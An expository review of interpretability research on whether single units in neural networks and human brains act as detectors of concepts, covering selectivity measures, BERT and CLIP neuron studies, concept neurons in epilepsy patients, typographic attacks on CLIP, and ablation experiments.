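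Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, also reduced the number of detectors considerably, while the network's accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. The team suspected that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more freely, but didn't test this.

### What counts as a detector

The sharpest criticism came from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), a group that included Jeffrey Bowers, the defender of local codes in the brain. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they tested 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, this time trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The test images were the 721,536 photographs the network had classified correctly.

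The strictest standard requires every member of a category to activate the unit more than anything else does, and no unit tested met it. A looser measure is the share of a category's pictures that activate the unit more than any picture of anything else does. The highest share for any unit was 8 per cent, for Monarch butterflies. Yet that same unit scored high on the usual measures, with a class selectivity index of 0.90 and 97 per cent precision among its strongest responses.

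Another butterfly unit shows where the disagreement comes from. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, so it easily met the 2014 standard for a detector. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarchs in the test. Another 72 Monarchs didn't activate the unit at all, and the rest were spread over the whole range in between. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs, but also a great many photographs of other things.

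Gale and colleagues measured that trade-off with informedness, which is the share of the category above a threshold minus the share of everything else above it. The highest score for any unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs, so at least 91 per cent of Monarchs passed the threshold and at most 9 per cent of other pictures did. The paper reports that more than 99 per cent of the pictures that passed were false alarms, but its own figures allow about 98 per cent at most, since 9 per cent of the other pictures is roughly 65,000, against 1,241 Monarchs. Either way, the main cause is the same as for the fur unit. Monarchs were 0.17 per cent of the photographs, so a unit that separates them well from most other things can still be wrong nearly every time it responds.

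The class selectivity index performed worse. In the layer just before the output, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit had an index of 0.81 for maypoles and almost the same for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common category among its strongest responses, at 14 per cent. When a unit's response to most pictures is zero, a few strong responses can give a category a high average. Across all the units, the correlation between the index and precision was only 0.38.

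Gale and colleagues also checked units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus", using 100,000 photographs of which 300 showed buses. One of these units had an average activation of 72.5 for buses and 22.8 for other pictures, yet none of the 100 photographs that activated it most showed a bus. For the best of the bus units, 58 of the top 100 did. That is still far above chance, since a random choice of 100 photographs would contain a bus less than a third of the time. Network Dissection also scores where in the picture a unit responds, whereas this test relied on ImageNet's single label for each photograph, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else would count as a false alarm.

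The two sides mean different things by "detector". Zhou and colleagues (2014) used the word for a unit whose strongest responses mostly share a theme, and Network Dissection used it for a unit whose strongest responses overlap with a labelled concept by more than a small amount. Gale and colleagues accept that the word is partly a matter of definition, but suggest that a unit might reasonably be called a detector if, at some threshold, it responds to most members of the category and its hits outnumber its false alarms. This standard is harder to meet for rarer categories. To meet it for Monarchs in this test, a unit could respond to no more than about 1 in 600 other pictures.

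Their results rule out units that identify an ImageNet category by themselves, at least among the units they tested, but not units that are highly selective for something else. For example, the butterfly units may well respond reliably to an orange and black pattern that Monarchs usually have and other things sometimes have.

Bowers and other colleagues had earlier found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The units appeared when a network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. A distributed code has trouble representing several things at once, as the two-unit code did with a dog and a car. An image classifier usually has to name only one thing at a time, which may be why it has no such units. But Gale and colleagues point out that the recurrent networks were also much smaller, so size could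 explain the difference instead.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Many claims about what a unit represents are based on the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this method can be unreliable in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran sentences from four collections through the model and examined the 768 numbers its last layer produces to summarize each sentence.

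One of these numbers, neuron 221, appeared to have a different meaning in each collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each pattern was clear enough that anyone who had used only one collection would have been confident in their interpretation.

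Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that had most activated a neuron (80 per cent), 27 of 33 that had most activated a random direction (82 per cent), and 4 of 29 made up of randomly picked sentences (14 per cent). So the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences, but they were no more common for neurons than for random directions. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

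Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not that direction represents a concept. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction are about different things in different collections. Differences between annotators contributed too, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

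This seems to conflict with the rotation test, in which units did far better than random directions, but the two studies used different criteria. Network Dissection tested whether a unit matched a concept from a fixed list, while the annotators accepted any pattern they could see. The studies also examined different kinds of "neurons". The BERT study used coordinates of the vector that the model passes from layer to layer, which, unlike AlexNet's units, don't have their own nonlinearity. It therefore provides less evidence about the neurons inside the model's MLP layers.

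Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meanings that were consistent across collections. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairings of a neuron with a common word followed a steady pattern, in which the word became more frequent, or less frequent, as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

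Feature visualisations are synthetic images of what most activates a unit, such as the blurred cat face of 2012. They have a similar weakness. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers sets of these images for units in AlexNet and asked whether the images had an object in common. In the two hidden layers tested this way, fewer than 5 per cent of units had images in which at least 80 per cent of volunteers agreed there was a common object. Even for those units, the object often did not match the photograph that activated the unit most.

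*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network processes these synthetic images the way it processes photographs. The study used the output units of Inception-V1, another image classifier, because the category each one stands for is known. For a category such as cats, it compared the activations that the synthetic image caused in each earlier layer with those caused by photographs of cats. A score of 1 meant they were as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant they were only as similar as photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

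They also altered networks to show how much a unit's synthetic image could differ from the photographs it responds to. In one design, they added a few units to a network so that an output unit responded to photographs of feathers while its synthetic image showed a doughnut. Doing this to every output unit, with the synthetic images shuffled among them, lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

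A feature visualisation finds the input that activates a unit most strongly, but two units can share that input and respond differently to nearly all others. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, knowing the inputs that produce a unit's maximum and minimum activations does not guarantee even a correct prediction of whether its activation for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them.

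### Descriptions written by language models

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to inspect. In 2023 Bills and colleagues introduced a method that uses one language model to describe the neurons of another, and applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* how the method also scores these descriptions. A model uses the description to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of a text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

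Suppose the description is "cats" and the text is "The cat sat near the dog". The simulated activations might be 10 for "cat" and 0 for the other five words. If the real neuron's activation is 10 for both "cat" and "dog" and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.63. On a text that mentions cats but no dogs, the same description would score 1. The choice of text matters as much here as it did for BERT. The score also depends on how well the simulating model can predict another model's activations. Kopf and colleagues note that nobody has established this.

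A different test needs no simulation. A language model writes ten short texts that fit the description, and the AUROC measures how often one of them activates the neuron more than a text drawn from 1,000 random ones. On a sample of neurons from GPT-2 XL, descriptions from the 2023 method scored 0.64 on average. That is better than the 0.5 expected from a worthless description, but about a third of the time a random text would still activate the neuron more than one written to fit the description. For Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta, descriptions from another method scored 0.55, with a margin of error that included 0.5.

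Low scores could mean that the descriptions are bad or that no short description fits. Kopf and colleagues suspected the second, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Their method, PRISM, sorts the examples that activate a neuron most strongly into five groups and describes each group. The five descriptions averaged 0.65 on GPT-2 XL and 0.52 on Llama, no better than the single descriptions. The best of the five for each neuron averaged 0.85 and 0.71.

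Taking the best of five descriptions inflates the score. Even if all five were worthless, and the ten texts for each behaved like independent random samples, the best score would average about 0.61. The results are clearly above that, so at least one of the five descriptions usually captures something that activates the neuron. The low averages show that most of the five are much less useful for predicting what the neuron will respond to, even though PRISM derives all of them from text that strongly activates it.

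## Abstraction: whether a unit responds to the idea or to its appearance

A unit could pass every selectivity test that uses photographs and still respond only to how cats look. Three kinds of unit might be called a "cat unit". A template matches one arrangement of shapes, such as a cat's face seen from the front. A visual category unit responds to cats in any pose, including a cat asleep with its face hidden. A concept unit responds to anything that stands for a cat, including a drawing or the written word.

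| Input | Template | Visual category | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face from the front | yes | yes | yes |
| Cat curled up, face hidden | no | yes | yes |
| Rough line drawing of a cat | perhaps | perhaps | yes |
| The written word "cat" | no | no | yes |
| Fox's face from the front | often | no | no |
| The written word "car" | no | no | no |

Le and colleagues tested their 2012 cat neuron only on pictures of cats' faces, so it may have responded just to the appearance of a cat's face rather than to the idea of a cat.

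The written word "cat" is the hardest test because it looks nothing like the animal. But a unit could pass it by combining a detector for cats with a detector for the letters c-a-t, which would only mean that the network had memorised one more shape. It would be better evidence of a concept if the unit responded to "kitten", "meow" and the Spanish "gato", but not to "car" or "cap".

### Neurons that respond to a name

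The best-known evidence for concept units comes from human brains. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy. To find where the seizures began, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus.

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. The team identified the pictures that had produced a response and, for each one, showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient reported whether it showed a human face.

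Over 21 sessions the electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the team could not separate. The team counted a response only if firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level. Of the 993 signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown.

To test whether a signal responded to the same subject in different pictures, the researchers calculated its AUROC for distinguishing pictures of that subject from all the others. They repeated the calculation for 99 random groups of pictures. For 51 signals, the AUROC was higher for the real subject than for any of the random groups. Thirty-eight of these signals responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to kinds of food.

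One neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and to none of the other 80 pictures. It fired about five times shortly after each of her photographs appeared and was otherwise almost silent. It did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt, so her presence in a picture was not enough to make it fire. The seven photographs varied in pose and clothing but all showed the same face, so the responses to them are by themselves evidence for a visual category but not for a concept.

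A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to pictures of Catwoman that did not show her. A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and one signal responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The buildings may simply look alike, but the response to the words suggests that the signal depended on what the patient thought the building was.

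Responses to names were uncommon. The team showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight of the 132 responsive signals responded to both a subject and its name but not to other names.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later report from the same group about a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written or spoken name. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue that neurons in this region tend not to represent sensory details, and that the neocortex supplies those details when a person remembers something.

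These neurons can respond when nothing in view stands for their concept. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) describes 61 such neurons in 12 patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons also responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things, but only when the task required the patient to compare those things with the neuron's concept. A visual template could not do this, and the finding also means that a response to a picture can reflect what the picture brings to mind.

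### One neuron per person?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each of these neurons stands for only one thing. Eight of their 51 signals responded to two subjects. The team also tested only a tiny sample of what the patients knew. If each neuron did stand for a single subject, they would have been very lucky to find it in about half an hour.

A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that each neuron responds to more than one thing. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. If 94 pictures show 94 different things, the chance that a given neuron responds to one of them is under 1 per cent. About three of the 343 single neurons should then have responded, but 64 did. Having many neurons for each thing would not change this estimate, because each neuron would still respond to only one thing. For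 64 to respond, each neuron would have to respond to around 20 of the 10,000 things, and each thing would activate about 2,000 of every million neurons.

A year later, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analyzed the recordings probabilistically in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They concluded that the results fit a sparse code, in which each neuron responds to a small fraction of things.

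The rough calculation probably overstates how many subjects each neuron responds to. Electrodes detect only neurons that fire, so a neuron whose one subject was never shown might go uncounted. The researchers also favoured subjects that each patient knew well, and more neurons may respond to those. These biases would need to have inflated the estimate about 20-fold for each neuron to respond to only one subject.

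Bowers can avoid this problem in a different way, because his version of the grandmother cell responds weakly to things it does not code for. Some of the recordings fit this version. The Winfrey neuron also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star on *Friends*. *A theory of the brain* mentions one neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals. The findings of Bausch and colleagues also help his case, because a picture of Kudrow may well make a patient think of Aniston.

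But this defence implies that, if each neuron codes for one thing out of 10,000, about 60 of the 64 responding neurons were responding to something other than what they code for. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" would then most likely code for somebody else. To check, researchers would need to find what activates the neuron most out of everything the patient knows, and they cannot show a patient 10,000 things in half an hour.

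Broad categories seem to involve many more neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* used a statistical model to predict a picture's category, out of five, from the activity of 721 neurons in 24 people, and found that the information was spread across the neurons in each group. Such a model assigns weight to any neuron that carries some useful information, so the result doesn't rule out a few highly selective neurons among them.

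### The Spider-Man unit

Researchers can show a unit in an artificial network as many pictures as they like. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues searched CLIP for units like the Halle Berry neuron. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector. OpenAI trained it on pictures and captions from the internet so that each picture's vector would be similar to its caption's.

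The team studied the last convolutional layer of the image network. This network receives only pixels, so a unit can respond to a word only if the word appears in the picture. For each unit, they examined feature visualisations, as well as the pictures and the images of English words that activated it most.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compared how units in the model CLIP and in Inception-V1, an older classifier, responded to photographs, drawings and written words. A Spider-Man unit in CLIP had the response pattern of a concept unit. It responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the word "spider". A face unit in Inception-V1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text, so it is at most a unit for a visual category.

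It is hard to say which concept a unit represents when it responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, which are different things that share part of a name. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topics, because they respond most to one subject and less to things people associate with it. They checked this for a unit that responded to Donald Trump by labelling about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. More than 90 per cent of the pictures with the strongest activations were related to Trump. Pictures of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated the unit more weakly.

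Some of the associations seem to depend on spelling. A unit for angels also responded to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Others clearly depend on meaning. One unit responded to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though they are spelled differently. However, the researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

Units of this kind are a minority for most sorts of concept. Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable, but that includes units for purely visual properties. In their most direct count, which was of units for places, they found 64 units, or 2.5 per cent of the layer, for which the five most activating words were all geographic. CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise, and represents them with combinations of units. OpenAI's *Multimodal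 neurons* reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the team could not find a San Francisco unit.

### A word that changes the answer

If units respond to a written word much as they respond to the thing it names, adding a word to a picture might change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. When they printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a Chihuahua, CLIP's probability for "pizza" rose to 83.7 per cent, and its probability for "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent. Handwritten labels on real objects often changed the classification too.

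To measure how often such attacks succeed, the team added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the model's classification changed to the intended category. The text altered about 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels.

| Text added | Intended category | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

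These are not typical rates, because the team chose the words after searching for ones that worked well.

One could take the attack as evidence that CLIP has concepts. The word "meow" is not the name of the category and looks nothing like "Siamese cat", so the attack can work only if CLIP links the sound cats make with the look of one breed.

A CLIP unit that responds to both photographs of cats and the word "meow" can be taken as evidence of abstraction, or equally as evidence that CLIP confuses words with things. Someone who understands what a cat is knows that the word "meow" on a photograph of a dog does not make the dog a cat. A single unit cannot make this distinction by itself. If a photograph of a cat and the word "meow" both give it an activation of 6, the next step in the network receives the same number either way.

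But the Halle Berry neuron also responds to a face and a name, and nobody thinks the patient confused the actress with her name. The confusion must therefore depend on what else the system represents and how it uses it. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives a dog unit an activation of 4, and adding the printed word "meow" gives a cat unit an activation of 6. A classifier that only compares the two will output "cat". If a third unit has an activation of 6 when there is printed text, the classifier can subtract that from the cat score, which drops to 0, and output "dog" instead. A photograph of a cat with no text keeps its cat score of 6 because nothing is subtracted. CLIP has a few units that respond to typography, so it has some of the information it would need to make this correction.

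A photograph of a pizza and a sign reading "pizza" both suit a caption about pizza, so CLIP's training rewarded it for treating them alike. Its units seem to represent the subject of a picture, in whatever form that subject appears. Representing a subject this way does abstract from appearance, but it is not the same as representing the concept of a kind of object.

This kind of interference affects people too. In the Stroop effect, people take longer and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP similar pictures, its error rate was very high, whereas people mostly slow down.

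### The sentiment neuron

A network that processes only text receives every concept as a string of characters, so a concept unit has to respond to the same idea in different words. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a well-known example in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for whether each review was favourable. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character.

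The team then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using the activations of all 4,096 units. On film reviews from the website IMDB, the activations of one unit fell into two clearly separate groups, one for each kind of review. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for the classifier that used all the units.

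The small gap doesn't show that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment was in that one unit, although Radford and colleagues took it to suggest this. If other units carried the same information, adding them would not improve the accuracy much either. The classifier's training also included a penalty that favours using few units, so the classifier would tend to rely on one unit even if several were equally good. Training a classifier on the other 4,095 units would have tested whether they carried the same information.

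The unit's accuracy is also weaker evidence of abstraction than it appears. An earlier method that relied on short sequences of words, with no deeper representation of meaning, scored 91.87 per cent on the same reviews. A unit that only counted favourable and unfavourable phrases might therefore do almost as well as this one. However, the unit works on film reviews even though the network was trained on product reviews, so it cannot depend only on phrases found in product reviews alone.

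The network as a whole performed worse on text that was less like its training data. It set records on short film and product reviews, but on a test of opinions in other kinds of writing it scored 88.5 per cent, compared with 93.3 for the best earlier method. On a large set of reviews of local businesses, it did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on short phrases. "How a customer rates a purchase" may therefore be a better description of what the network learned than "sentiment".

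In one test, the researchers used the network to write reviews while they held the unit at a fixed value. With the unit at 1, the reviews were favourable ("Best hammock ever!"). With it at −1, they were mostly complaints, though some contained praise as well. The team suspected the praise appeared because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The experiment shows that the unit influences what the network writes, but the paper gives only a handful of examples and doesn't measure how often setting the unit produced the intended sentiment.

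### Units shared between sound, pictures and text

Researchers have since looked for concept units in language models that also take in images or sound. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) groups neurons by whether they respond mainly to images, mainly to text, or to both. Neurons that respond to both usually do so for related content, such as pictures of doughnuts and words about doughnuts. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) applies a similar division to sparse autoencoder features.

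Neurons that respond to visual concepts can exist even in a model that learned only from text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment in which Schwettmann and colleagues connected an image network to such a language model, which they did not retrain. Neurons in the language model's deeper layers responded to particular visual concepts and influenced the captions it wrote.

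The most detailed recent test uses sound. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) played recordings to three models and separately gave them short written descriptions of what the recordings contained. The labels included five emotions, eight languages and nine animals, including the cat. For each label, the team listed the 100 or 200 MLP neurons whose activation on recordings with that label most exceeded their activation on recordings with other labels. They made a second list from the written descriptions and kept the neurons on both lists.

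The two lists of neurons overlapped far more than chance would produce, and the overlap was larger when the labels matched (for example, the sound of a dog and text about a dog) than when they didn't. But each label had a group of shared neurons rather than a single one. The comparison was narrow, since a neuron could qualify for "cat" by distinguishing cats from cows, crows, dogs, frogs, hens, pigs, roosters and sheep.

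Lin and colleagues tested whether the shared neurons mattered by changing their activations while a model listened to a recording that did not match the target label. They added a multiple of the difference between the neurons' average activations on text about the target label and on text about the sound actually playing. In 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label, this made the model give the target answer significantly more often than changing random neurons did. It worked for 13 of 15 combinations with emotions but only 12 of 27 with animals. In one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the change could make the model report a happy speaker for every silent recording, compared with 20 per cent of silent recordings without the change and 45 per cent with the most effective random set. In a separate test of whole tasks, the team switched off shared neurons that made up between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent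 of that model's MLP neurons.

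## Causal role: whether the network uses the unit and could do without it

Tests of selectivity and abstraction measure what makes a unit respond, which depends on the weights leading into it. Its effect on the rest of the network depends on the weights leading out. A unit can respond strongly to cats without influencing anything, as Google's 2012 cat neuron did. It can also make the network less likely to choose the category it seems to represent. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the features most active for a category were not the ones that drove the network to choose it, and tended to work against that choice.

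### Removing units and switching them on

To ablate a unit, researchers fix its activation at one value for every input and see how the network's output changes. The fixed activation gives the rest of the network no information about the input. Zero ablation fixes the activation at zero, and mean ablation fixes it at the unit's average over some set of inputs. In steering, researchers raise or lower the activation to see whether the output changes as expected, for example from "dog" to "cat".

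A unit is necessary for recognising cats if the network fails to recognise them without it. Sufficiency can mean two things. A unit is sufficient to produce the answer "cat" if switching it on makes the network give that answer whatever the picture shows. A group of units is sufficient for recognising cats if the network still recognises them after researchers remove the rest of the layer.

Suppose a network has two identical cat units, each with an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else. The network outputs "cat" when the sum of their activations passes a threshold.

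| Picture and intervention | Sum | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, nothing changed | 2 | cat | cat |
| Cat, one unit removed | 1 | cat | not cat |
| Cat, both units removed | 0 | not cat | not cat |
| Dog, one unit switched on | 1 | cat | not cat |

With a threshold of 0.5, removing either unit changes no answers, but if both are removed the network can no longer recognise cats. Each unit is sufficient for the answer "cat", and neither is necessary. Someone who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. With a threshold of 1.5, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient. The units are perfectly selective in both cases, so measuring their selectivity can't distinguish the two kinds of network.

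### Selective units and overall performance

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set units to zero and measured how much the network's loss, a graded measure of its errors, rose on test pictures. They then compared this rise with each unit's class selectivity index for its preferred category.

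A unit's selectivity and its importance to the network were almost unrelated in the digit network, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers there was no relationship. Removing highly selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In a post for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), Morcos and Barrett wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing neurons, which respond to a seemingly random assortment of pictures.

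The experiments also showed that networks that do better on new pictures rely less on individual units. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed units, these networks got worse faster than networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled pictures. The five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Removing one unit from a network that works well should therefore have little effect, whatever the unit represents.

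Morcos and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to units selective for features such as fur or wheels, because they had measured selectivity only for whole categories. They also averaged the damage over all the categories, and the main reply to their paper was about this average.

### Damage to single categories

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from image classifiers, including an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. They measured the damage to each category separately because overall accuracy can hide a large loss in one category. If accuracy on one of 365 equally common categories falls by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points.

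Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered this network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points.

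Almost any change to a network will noticeably reduce its accuracy on the worst-hit of 365 categories, so these figures need a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the earlier Network Dissection work, and removed one of the new axes instead of a unit. The worst-hit category lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit. Information about particular categories was therefore more concentrated in units than in arbitrary directions.

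Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the DeepMind result, since removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less. But it reduced accuracy more for the category it affected most. Both findings can hold if a selective unit matters a lot to a few categories and an unselective one matters a little to many. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered to most categories, some to particular ones and some to none.

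A unit's responses only partly predict which categories depend on it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from measures such as selectivity, which category would suffer most from the removal of each unit. On networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing.

No category depended on just one unit. Removing units one after another, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given category, lowered that accuracy by an average of 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

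The way a network is trained affects how much it depends on single units. In one experiment, dropout switched off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. Removing any one unit from the trained network then did much less damage to the category it affected most. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable units, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent. A network trained with dropout benefits from having the same information in several units, because any one of them may be switched off during training.

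### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether groups of units were necessary and sufficient for recognizing a scene. They used a VGG-16 network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone hurt recognition. They used training pictures for the ranking and new pictures to test the groups.

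The table gives results for ski resorts in per cent. The first column of figures is for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would score 50, and the second is for naming all 365 kinds of scene.

| Units kept in the layer | Ski resort or not | All scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
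| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The scores in the first column give equal weight to ski resorts and other scenes. If the network almost never mistook another scene for a ski resort, these scores mean that it recognised about 63 per cent of ski resorts when intact, 28 per cent without the four units and 7 per cent without the 20. The results for other scenes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered the score to 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

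So about 4 per cent of the layer was necessary for recognising a given scene, and nearly sufficient. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes. None was specific to ski resorts, so the network represented "ski resort" as a pattern over units for its parts, much as the 1981 reading model represented a word as a pattern over letter units. Across the layer, units that were important to many scenes also tended to match a labelled concept best.

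Bau and colleagues then studied an image generator, a network that produces a picture from a list of random numbers. The network computes its units' activity before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" cannot be detecting trees in the picture. The team chose the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees in generated pictures of churches. Removing them reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent over 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. But nearly half of the tree area also remained, so other units must be able to produce trees.

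To add doors, the team set 20 door units to a high activation at one position in the picture. This usually produced a door of a suitable size and style on a building, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never produced one in the sky or on a tree. The door units were sufficient to produce a door only in a suitable setting, which other units represented.

In a generator trained on pictures of kitchens, the activity of one unit distinguished pictures with a large window from pictures without one 78.2 per cent of the time. But the network often generated large windows while this unit was inactive, so it did not need the unit to generate a window.

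### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens to a network that learned its task with the unit present. A different network might have learned the task without any such unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimise:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The average covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective.

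In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the average selectivity index was normally 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6 per cent. When training penalised selectivity enough to lower the index to 0.22, accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it declined once the index fell below about 0.10. Another network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 per cent in accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal level. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even with the smallest reward tried, and a strong reward reduced it to around 25 per cent.

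The penalty applies only to single units, so a network could avoid it by moving the same information into directions that combine several units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved it from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, though, it hardly changed, so selective directions apparently remained there even though selective units did not.

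These results show that a network can classify images well with very little class selectivity in its units. They don't rule out that it needs units for concepts such as snow, because snow occurs in many categories and a unit that responds to it would have a low selectivity index for any one of them.

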